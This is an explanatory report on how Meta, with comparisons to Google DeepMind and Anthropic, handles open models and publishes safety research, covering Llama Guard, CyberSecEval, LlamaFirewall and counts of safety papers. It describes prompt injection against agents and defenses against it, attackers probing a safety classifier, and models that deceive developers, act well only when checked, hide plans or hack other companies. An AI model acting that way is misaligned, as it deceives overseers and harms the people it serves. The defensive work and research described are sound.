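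That same month, Google and Google DeepMind founded the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that Shah and Anca Dragan, another safety researcher at the company, wrote one of the first four. They argued that developers and regulators might limit how much reasoning a model can do without leaving a readable trace, or require developers to show that they can monitor less transparent models equally well. Such a limit could restrict Google's own designs, so the institute does more than promote the company's products. But an essay doesn't give outsiders the data and methods that a research paper would.

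Outsiders also depend on former employees to reveal papers the company has blocked, and some of those employees had signed contracts that discouraged them from speaking. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work said their agreements barred them from criticising the company for life. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, Google said it had removed the lifelong restriction from new employees' contracts, but it didn't change existing ones.

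British law overrides such a clause when a worker discloses certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes and dangers to health and safety. It might protect a researcher who revealed that Google had suppressed evidence of a dangerous flaw, but probably not one who revealed that the company had delayed a useful safety paper for commercial reasons. Without that protection, the researcher would have to rely on the executive's assurance.

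## Meta's open-science tradition and the safety work it produced

In its early years, Meta's FAIR laboratory required its scientists to publish. Its founding head, Yann LeCun, told a London audience that open research there was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement", as Shead reported in *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*. Google DeepMind's scientists, by contrast, complained in 2025 that they had to argue for permission to publish.

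### What FAIR released

By 2020, FAIR was publishing almost all of its work and releasing most of its code, datasets and tools, according to TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020). Joelle Pineau, who led the laboratory until May 2025, said in University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty* that FAIR had shared more than 1,000 pieces of code, models and datasets, which had been downloaded more than 2.7 billion times in total.

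FAIR released models often, but with more exceptions. In 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta engineer Susan Zhang explained in the announcement that anyone could download the code and some smaller versions, but researchers had to request access to the largest. Pineau told University Affairs that Meta had withheld a model that could copy a person's voice from a single sample, because nobody could yet mark synthetic speech reliably enough to prevent misuse.

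Meta also did not promise to open the models inside its products. Pineau said in a 2024 MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, *Building Connections Through Open Research*, that the company often opened its research models but not necessarily those in production, because opening those could expose it to "undue attacks".

### Why FAIR chose openness

LeCun thought openness would bring faster progress. He told TNW that Facebook's main problem was that nobody yet had the science it needed, and that being ahead of Google mattered little because the gap was "never more than a few months". In 2014, for example, FAIR posted a paper on giving neural networks a long-term memory, and DeepMind posted one on a very similar idea three days later. Many FAIR researchers also held university posts. In a blog post about these partnerships, Facebook (2018) described open publication as the way to make progress.

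Openness also helped FAIR recruit. LeCun said that forbidding scientists to discuss their work would "basically ruin their career". Apple was the obvious example at the time, since its researchers could attend conferences but didn't give talks there about their work.

Pineau put more weight on scrutiny. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that researchers take more care over quality, safety and privacy when they know outsiders will examine their data and tests. When Meta released OPT-175B, she told IEEE Spectrum that the checking should be done "by community researchers, not inside closed research labs". She later said that outsiders had found flaws in Meta's Llama language models and had suggested better ways to reduce their risks.

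These reasons seem to have been sincere, but openness also carried little commercial risk for Meta, which made its money from social networks and not from selling access to models. LeCun thought competitors would struggle to use FAIR's technology against a company with Facebook's ability to deploy it, and Pineau said the strength of Meta's products came from their users, not from "a secret sauce about AI". That argument weakens if a company starts to compete on the quality of its models. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*), although by August 2026 he was promoting open models again (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

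### Zuckerberg's argument that open models are safer

In January 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta wanted to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". Nover reported in *Why Meta opened up* that the plan had alarmed critics. That July, Zuckerberg made the safety case for open source in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1, a model family whose largest model had 405 billion parameters. He distinguished unintentional harm, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, from intentional harm, such as a criminal using a model to attack computers.

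He expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because more people could inspect them, and compared them to Linux, the free operating system that programmers around the world read and repair. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, thought the comparison failed. CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) cites Hinton's remarks to Wired that people can't scrutinise AI models as they can other software, and that some will adapt them for "very bad" purposes.

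Flaws are harder to find in Llama than in Linux, where anyone can read the code and locate the faulty line. People who download the largest Llama 3.1 model get 405 billion numbers, without the training data that shaped them. Flaws in Llama are also harder to repair. Linux users install a security patch because the flaw threatens them, but a criminal who benefits from a flaw in a model won't fix it, and Meta can't update copies on other people's machines. Zuckerberg was still partly right, because outsiders can use tools such as circuit tracing on Llama but not on Claude.

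Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop criminals from causing intentional harm, much as Meta polices its social networks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied in TIME's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Intensified the Battle for AI’s Future* that an attacker "needs only to get lucky once" while defenders must succeed every time. He pointed out that a virus can kill within days, while a treatment can take years to reach people.

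Miotti's example is hard for Zuckerberg to answer, because a government can't manufacture and distribute a vaccine with computing power alone. Zuckerberg's argument works better for computer security, where a company can use a model to find holes in its own software before an attacker does. Even there, Meta has an advantage over spammers partly because it has better systems, and it would lose some of that advantage by giving them the same model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, added that attacks would do the most damage in countries with few resources for defence.

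Zuckerberg's third premise was that openness would stop a few companies from accumulating too much power. He also argued that China could steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mainly deprive universities and small businesses. Miotti responded to the point about theft by saying that Zuckerberg proposed "to just give it to them for free". Chaudhry objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian governments would use Llama to strengthen themselves.

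Releasing open weights also left Meta with a good deal of power. Its licence required any company with more than 700 million users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. Training the Llama 3.1 models took about 39 million hours of computing time on high-end chips, so almost nobody who downloaded one could have trained its successor. Developers depended on Meta for new versions, and it has since kept some of its leading models closed.

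Zuckerberg had other reasons to want open models to succeed. CJR and TIME noted his resentment of Apple's control over what Meta could offer on iPhones, and TIME pointed to proposed American laws that might have restricted open releases. His argument could still be correct, but its premises need evidence that he mostly didn't provide in the essay.

### Openness didn't decide what to study

Even if Zuckerberg was right, he was arguing for releasing models and didn't promise that Meta would study particular dangers or publish the results of its safety tests. FAIR's older publishing rule had a similar limit. It applied only to research that someone had already done, so FAIR could have published every paper it wrote and still contributed nothing on deceptive AI if nobody there worked on it.

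The rule also didn't favour safety research over capability research. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that Meta gave researchers data about how it had trained OPT-175B. Pineau defended the release by saying that scrutiny by others is "an important part of research". Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would generally have kept such information private.

FAIR's safety publications therefore depended on which dangers its researchers took seriously, and LeCun was known to doubt the largest ones. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people evolved the urge to dominate others, so a machine could be very intelligent without sharing it. They accepted that AI could bring other dangers, such as new weapons and lost jobs.

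LeCun also thought human-level AI was a long way off. He told TNW that researchers didn't know how many "brick walls" stood between them and a machine as intelligent as a rat, let alone a person. In a 2024 post on X, he wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people. That October, he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity's survival was "complete B.S."

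He still saw a need for safeguards, and proposed designing future systems to act only in pursuit of explicit objectives, some of which would serve as guardrails. But if he was right about current models, experiments on how to control a superhuman version of them were premature, and withholding their weights would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Pineau's priorities were similar. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that she didn't "spend a lot of time planning for the existential threat", because the scenarios were too abstract to study rigorously. She preferred to measure present harms, such as bias against minorities and false information. Neither she nor LeCun described these views as a rule about what FAIR could study, and LeCun had stopped running the laboratory day to day in 2018. Still, the opinions of its two best-known leaders probably had some effect on what people chose to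 work on. Fortune (2025) reported in November that LeCun was leaving Meta.

### Llama Guard

Meta's best-known safety tools came mostly from the teams that built and secured Llama. In December 2023, the company launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools for developers. One of the first was Llama Guard, a language model that checks conversations between a user and another AI model for unsafe content.

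Inan and colleagues described how it works in *Llama Guard* (2023):

1. The developer gives Llama Guard a list of forbidden categories with a description of each. The original list had six, including violence and hate, illegal weapons, and suicide and self-harm.
2. The developer adds the conversation and asks Llama Guard to check either the user's message or the AI's reply.
3. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it also names the categories involved.
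4. The probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" as its first word serves as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it.

A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. A children's homework helper might therefore use a lower threshold than a tool for crime novelists.

Meta's researchers made Llama Guard, a safety classifier, by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 14,000 labelled examples. They took the user messages from a safety dataset released by Anthropic, a competitor, used Llama to write replies, and had Meta's in-house testers label the results.

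Meta's researchers also wanted developers to be able to change the rules without retraining Llama Guard. In some training examples, they deleted the category that a message had violated from the list of rules and changed the correct answer to "safe". The model then had to rely on the list it was given, because memorising which messages were bad would sometimes produce the wrong answer.

The paper compared Llama Guard with two existing moderation tools, Google's Perspective and one from OpenAI. It scored them by average precision, which is high if a tool finds most harmful messages without flagging many harmless ones. A perfect score is 1.

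| Test, December 2023 | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test of users' messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test of AI replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own tests is weak evidence that it works better than other tools, because Meta had trained it to apply the same categories. It was roughly as good as OpenAI's tool on datasets from outside Meta, which are a more informative test. Every tool did much worse on ToxicChat than on OpenAI's dataset.

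Later versions of Llama Guard covered more categories and languages. In July 2024, Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies in an internal English test, compared with about 8% for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, could also check images.

Anyone can study Llama Guard's mistakes, retrain it and run it with any company's model. But attackers can also download it and test messages until they find one it misses. Inan and colleagues acknowledged that someone might trick Llama Guard with instructions hidden in a conversation, because it is itself a language model. Llama Guard is also optional, and a criminal running Llama at home can leave it out, so it does little to answer Miotti's objection.

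### Testing and defending against cyberattacks

Purple Llama also included CyberSecEval, a set of tests for whether a model writes insecure code or agrees to help with cyberattacks. The insecure code tests have the model complete a program, then check the result for known bad practices, such as outdated encryption. In the first version, from December 2023, Meta tested seven models from its own Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family. The models suggested insecure code in about 30% of cases and complied with roughly half of the requests for help with an attack. More capable models tended to suggest insecure code more often, perhaps because they had learned to imitate people's flawed code more closely.

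Meta extended the tests in 2024 to cover other dangers. Sixty-two Meta employees tried to break into simulated computer systems for CyberSecEval 3, with and without help from the largest Llama 3.1 model. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from using the model. A study of that size could easily miss a modest benefit, and it tested only a 2024 model. But because Meta published the method, others could repeat the study on stronger models.

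*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa et al., 2025) describes a system for protecting AI agents, which can browse websites, send emails or run programs for a user. An attacker can hide instructions on a web page in the hope that an agent will follow them, which is called prompt injection. The system has three parts. PromptGuard 2 looks for attempts to override an agent's instructions, AlignmentCheck compares the agent's reasoning with what the user asked for, and CodeShield checks any code the agent writes for security flaws.

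The researchers tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks and attacks. Using both tools cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%. The paper included both results, so developers could judge whether the extra safety was worth the drop in completed tasks.

AlignmentCheck is the Meta tool closest to the alignment research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like Google DeepMind's work on chain of thought, it relies on the model's written reasoning. Meta designed it mainly to catch honest agents that an attacker has misled, which are easier to catch than agents with their own reasons to hide their plans.

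### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta published its safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. Like other leading developers, it had promised one at a summit in Seoul the year before. Under the framework, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then assesses how much a model would help someone cause them.

| Risk level | What the model would do | Meta's planned response |
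|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario | Stop development if it can't reduce the risk, and limit access to a few experts |
| High | Help significantly, but not enough to carry it out | Keep the model internal and reduce the risk before any release |
| Moderate | Not help significantly | Release the model with suitable safeguards |

This made Zuckerberg's "responsibly" more specific, since Meta now described models that it wouldn't release at all. The word "uniquely" could weaken this limit, because Meta could argue that its model made no difference if criminals could already get the same help from another company's open model. Several companies could reason this way in turn, each releasing a slightly more dangerous model than the last.

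The outcomes in Meta's framework all involved people misusing AI. It set no threshold for a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control, while Google DeepMind's updated framework, published the same week, discussed deceptive models. The omission is consistent with LeCun's and Pineau's views, though Meta didn't give those views as the reason.

### Alignment topics Meta published little about

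Meta's accounts of its research give alignment very little space. In its 2018 retrospective, Facebook highlighted FAIR's work on memory, learning without labelled data, text, translation, software tools and images, but no safety project. In Meta's 2023 retrospective, Pineau promised to work "safely and responsibly" and described advances in vision, translation, speech and Llama, but didn't mention any alignment research. Companies choose such highlights to impress people, so they are better evidence of what Meta was proud of than of everything it published.

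Meta has published some alignment research. Its 2023 paper on Llama 2 explained in detail how the company used RLHF, with separate models to score answers for helpfulness and safety. Anthropic has never described the training of a commercial Claude model in as much detail. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, released Captum, a free interpretability library. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), researchers from FAIR and the University of Edinburgh drew graphs of a Llama model's internal steps, much like Anthropic's, and used them to detect errors in the model's reasoning.

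Meta appears to have published much less on models that hide their goals during training, on containing a model that may be working against its developer, and on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, touches on supervision because it trains a model on its own judgements of its answers. But the researchers presented the method mainly as a way to improve performance, and didn't test whether the model would still judge honestly as it became more capable.

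Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published experiments on whether models deceive people or behave differently when they recognise a test. Meta doesn't appear to have published a comparable series to test LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for control, which he argued for mostly in essays, interviews and social-media posts. He could reasonably reply that nobody should expect a laboratory to study dangers it considers imaginary, but some of the other two laboratories' results bear directly on his view.

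## Meta's added review and its partly closed models, 2025–2026

In 2025 Meta became more cautious about releasing its models, a change Zuckerberg announced himself. Unnamed people told a news site that Meta also made it harder that year for FAIR's researchers to publish. The two changes are separate, so the fact that Meta began opening models again in 2026 doesn't show whether papers also became easier to publish.

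### Zuckerberg's caution about open models

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short Meta letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, by which Meta means AI that surpasses people in every way, was "now in sight". He wanted to share its benefits "as broadly as possible" but expected "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't name a model, a danger or a test for deciding what to release, so he didn't commit Meta to keeping any model closed.

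Zuckerberg had voiced some of this caution in 2024, when he told a podcast that a significant change in AI's abilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

Later that day, a JPMorgan analyst asked Zuckerberg how his thinking on open source had changed. In Meta's transcript, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he replied that it hadn't "particularly changed", because Meta had always opened some of its models and kept others closed. He expected Meta to remain a leader in open source. But he said some models were becoming too big for most other people to use, and Meta would have to consider whether releasing them was "really just primarily helping competitors". He turned to the safety concerns in his letter only after making these points.

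The worry about competitors is hard to reconcile with his 2024 statement that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to closed models. Meta still wasn't earning much from generative AI in July 2025, and its finance chief, Susan Li, said on the same call that she didn't expect it to add meaningfully to revenue that year or the next. But Meta was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals, and an open model would have given them some of the results for free.

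The point about size is weaker, because a model too large for a home computer can still run at a university or on rented servers. Meta also released the weights of a model with about twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 in October 2026.

### The extra review at FAIR

In October 2025 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that FAIR would have to put its research through an additional review before publishing it. Six people described the reaction at FAIR, where some researchers saw the rule as a new restriction on their freedom to share their work. Two of the people also said the changes had bothered LeCun so much that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist.

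The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cites six people as sources for the rule itself, which makes the rule sound better supported than it was. The Decoder's summary doesn't include a reply from Meta.

Meta's motive has the weakest sourcing. The Information wrote that Meta had pushed FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which "can help the company's competitors". It didn't attribute this to anyone, so the remark about competitors may be the reporters' own explanation. That explanation is believable because Zuckerberg had given the same reason for keeping some models closed, though he wasn't talking about papers.

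"Additional review" could mean one more signature or a power to block papers. The Financial Times had been more specific about Google DeepMind, describing a six-month delay for some papers. The phrase also doesn't show whether Meta's reviewers treat safety research differently. The rule reportedly applied only to FAIR, and most of Meta's best-known safety tools, such as Llama Guard, came from other teams, so it would matter more for work like FAIR's 2025 paper on detecting errors in a model's reasoning.

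FAIR had been losing influence well before the new rule. In May 2025 CNBC reported, citing former employees, that Meta had told its researchers to work more closely with product teams from 2023. The group that built Llama had since taken some of FAIR's staff and computing power. Research with little bearing on Meta's main business, such as using AI to improve drug treatments, had become a lower priority.

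A Meta spokesperson told CNBC that "our commitment to FAIR remains strong". Rob Fergus, who was returning from Google DeepMind to run FAIR, called the company's commitment to long-term research "unwavering". These statements came months before the reported rule and didn't address publication. Meta could keep funding long-term research while making the results harder to publish.

Some extra review might have helped readers. LeCun told the Financial Times that Llama 4's published "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. A careful reviewer could have stopped this, but Llama 4 came from Meta's AI product side, and the reported review rule covered FAIR.

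### The job cuts and LeCun's departure

On 22 October 2025 Meta told staff that it was cutting about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang wrote in a memo that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to make a decision, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The cuts spared TBD Lab, the new group that develops Meta's most advanced models. The cuts fell hardest on FAIR and on the product and infrastructure teams, according to Thubron's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave company*.

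The cuts make the effect of the review harder to measure, though they aren't evidence of a stricter rule, and Wang's explanation for them had nothing to do with publishing. If a laboratory loses a fifth of its researchers and the rest publish at the same rate, it will produce a fifth fewer papers even if reviewers approve every one. Anyone who finds that FAIR published less in 2026 would have to account for its smaller staff before attributing the drop to the review.

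LeCun announced to colleagues on 19 November that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company, and Meta planned to partner with it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The evidence that he left because of the publication rule is mostly what two unnamed people remembered him saying in September. The Decoder reported that he had also considered stepping down because Meta had named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its superintelligence division.

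In the interview with the Financial Times, LeCun emphasised other reasons. He considered large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, while Meta's new recruits were fully committed to them. He also disliked reporting to Wang, who he said had no research experience, and objected that "you don't tell a researcher what to do". He was talking about the reporting line, though the remark could also cover being told what to publish.

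He did suspect that many people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end, but he said he wouldn't change his opinions. His complaint was about pressure on his public opinions, not about the review of papers.

His departure may still have affected publishing at FAIR. LeCun had made open research a requirement there, and Pineau, its other senior advocate, had left in May. Their successors could continue that tradition, but researchers who wanted to contest a reviewer's decision had lost two powerful allies.

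### Muse Spark and the return to open weights

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a "clean break" from Llama. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta also withheld the model's code and design details. But Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, and over the next six months Meta released both open and closed models.

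| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's own products, with access for selected partners under consideration |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open | Free download under a permissive licence |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Meta's own products and its paid service for developers |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open | Free download, with limits on large companies that sell access |

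Zuckerberg's worry about superintelligence doesn't easily explain the decision on Muse Spark. Quartz relayed a Bloomberg report that an unnamed Meta executive had admitted the model was behind rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in some areas. Safety could still have been a reason, since Meta can't fix copies on other people's machines, but competition seems at least as likely, because Meta was trying to catch up.

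Muse Glimmer was a much smaller release. Meta derived it from Muse Spark, and it can run on a single graphics chip, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. On the same day, Meta promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Muse Spark Open followed about nine weeks later. It uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. This reduces the computation it needs, but the computer must still store all 816 billion.

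Three days before that release, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable series so far. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This policy is clearer than Zuckerberg's "careful", and it fits all four releases. The performance reason is harder to understand than the security one, because releasing a model's weights doesn't make it work worse. Wang may have meant that Meta can run its largest models better on its own servers, or that it wants to keep its lead.

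Giving models away could now also hurt Meta's business, because it sells access to Muse Wonder and a free model of the same quality would compete with it. The licence for Muse Spark Open protects that business too. It requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The restriction doesn't affect a university that wants to study the model.

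According to Mint, Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open models, and that the model had passed the company's release criteria. The training should make careless misuse harder, but it probably protects less against a skilled attacker, who can retrain the model to undo it.

### The August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg set out his case for wide access to AI in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on 10 August 2026 alongside Muse Glimmer. His argument about safety runs roughly as follows:

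1. People disagree about what is good, so a single dominant superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'.
2. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer.
3. It is therefore safer to spread superintelligence widely than to leave it with a few companies, governments or AI systems.
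4. Some people will misuse it, but those defending against them will have more computing power and sometimes better models.
5. The most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg said in an interview with Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

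The lawyer example makes the argument look stronger than it is. Lawyers on both sides follow the same rules in front of a judge, so the advantages of better lawyers should mostly cancel out if everyone has them. The example doesn't answer Miotti's earlier objection about viruses. Zuckerberg partly concedes the point, saying that biological and chemical risks call for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem. He says developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. But by then, thousands of people might already have downloaded an open model.

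His case is again better in computer security, and this time he gives a recent example. He points out that companies dealing with security incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, had used open models to repair weaknesses without needing permission from a closed model's developer.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, criticized the essay, pointing to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but objected that only Meta would benefit if everybody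 used its systems.

Lane's objection is a problem for the third step of the argument. If a billion people use agents built on the same model, the agents could all share the same fault, so those people are not a billion independent checks. Zuckerberg says the balance would be better with several leading developers whose models have different values, but Meta can't bring that about by distributing its own models.

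### The essay and the caution of 2025

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. In 2025 Zuckerberg already wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence widely, and in 2026 he promised only to "resume releasing some open source models". But "resume" implies that Meta had stopped, and a year earlier he had assured investors that Meta's thinking hadn't changed and that it would continue to open its work.

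His reasoning changed more than his promises did. In 2025, he treated the approach of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about open models. In 2026, he treated it mainly as a reason to give as many people as possible access to AI, and warned that restricting what people can use leads to centralisation.

The best way to reconcile them is to separate using a model from having its weights. Meta can avoid keeping Muse Wonder for itself by offering it to the public through its own service, without letting anyone download it. It can then release the weights of somewhat weaker models. For a time, defenders would also have access to better models than attackers could modify on their own computers, which is close to Zuckerberg's fourth step. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can find and fix weaknesses in important systems early.

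This position is more defensible than opening everything, but it gives up part of his argument about power. People who use Muse Wonder through Meta's service depend on Meta, which can change the model, raise the price or cut them off. They would have an independent check on the company only if they could run a comparable model themselves. Wang's policy is therefore compatible with Zuckerberg's essay if Meta's open models stay a few months behind its closed ones, but Meta's releases won't provide the balance of power the essay describes if that gap grows to several years.

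### What Meta says about publishing safety work

Zuckerberg's essay is about 6,500 words long and doesn't mention publishing research papers. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, but he gives them no role in deciding what researchers may publish. He wants developers to share unfinished models with the government, not the public.

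One passage in the essay could even justify more secrecy. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". LeCun argued the opposite when he ran FAIR, saying that a lead of a few months over Google hardly mattered. A company that values two months so highly has an obvious reason to delay a paper on a better training method. It has much less reason to delay a paper on a safety test, unless the paper also reveals how the model works or makes it look bad.

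Meta has made more specific promises about its products. It said in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that it had trained the models not to share private information without permission and to refuse harmful requests, while still letting developers look for flaws in their own code. It also promised a full report with further safety evaluations "soon". Such a report can describe how a particular model behaved in Meta's tests, as the company's earlier safety report on Muse Spark did, but promising one doesn't commit Meta to publishing methods that other developers could use.

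Zuckerberg's view of alignment may also affect how much of this research Meta does. He defines alignment as making sure agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. He argues that people won't trust personal agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, developers "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". On this view, ordinary use would solve many of the problems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind give to alignment researchers.

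But people often adopt products with faults they can't see. Users would soon notice an agent that ignored their instructions but would be much less likely to notice one that behaved well only when it expected someone to check. Finding that kind of fault takes deliberate experiments.

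## How much safety research each company publishes

Several groups have tried to measure how much safety research AI companies publish, mostly by counting papers. In the latest count, Anthropic is a little ahead of Google DeepMind, and both are far ahead of Meta. The order changes with the dates a study covers, how it defines safety and how it credits papers written jointly by several organisations.

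### Three counts of safety papers

In an early count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They chose these three companies, and not Meta, because they considered them the leading developers. Each paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to be relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

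Of the 80 papers found, 31 were about better ways to use human feedback, a category that includes RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate. Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and 9 about safety tests. Only one was about "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have faults, which Anthropic said in 2023 it planned to study. None was about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

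Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covered all three companies, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a much broader definition of safety, which includes technical and policy work on reducing harm from AI or making models more reliable, both before and after release, and so covers subjects such as bias and privacy. They used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers and found 1,178 on "safety and reliability" among 9,439 on generative AI. Companies contributed to 383 of the 1,178.

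Google DeepMind published more of these safety papers than any of the universities, but Strauss and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of it for citations. They also found that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas they considered high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. So a company can publish a lot of safety research without revealing much about how its products affect people.

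The newest count comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out capability research, model cards and papers on hallucinations (a model's false statements). Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks companies' safety practices, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

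| Safety papers | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 9 |

The Future of Life Institute lists 56 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, or about 2.3 a month. Delaney and colleagues, who used a similar definition, found about 2.6 a month for the same three companies. The two counts agree fairly well, and because different people compiled them, the agreement makes both more believable.

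The yearly counts are too small to show much about the publication rules that the press reported in 2025. Google DeepMind published 13 papers in 2023, nine in 2025 and seven in the first five months of 2026. A six-month embargo could explain this pattern by delaying some papers until the next year, but it could also be chance. Meta published one paper in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026, after reports of an extra review at FAIR. A stricter rule would normally reduce the number of papers rather than raise it, but this one applied only to FAIR, and other Meta teams may have written the papers.

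Strauss and colleagues found that published generative AI research of all kinds declined between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons and had shifted its attention to Gemini. Its safety papers fell only from 13 to 11 that year, so it may have cut back less on safety research than on other work.

### Ranking the three companies

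Anthropic has published the most safety papers of the three companies, with 46 in total. At the end of 2024, Google DeepMind was first, with 24 papers to Anthropic's 18, but in 2025 Anthropic published more than twice as many as Google DeepMind.

Google is a much bigger company and publishes far more research of every kind, so it might be fairer to compare safety papers as a share of all papers. No single study gives both numbers for each company, but a rough calculation is possible. It divides the safety papers from 2023 and 2024 in the Future of Life Institute's list by the number of generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues credit to each company:

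- Anthropic: 18 ÷ 62 = 29%
- Meta: 5 ÷ 64 = 8%
- Google DeepMind: 24 ÷ 969 = 2.5%

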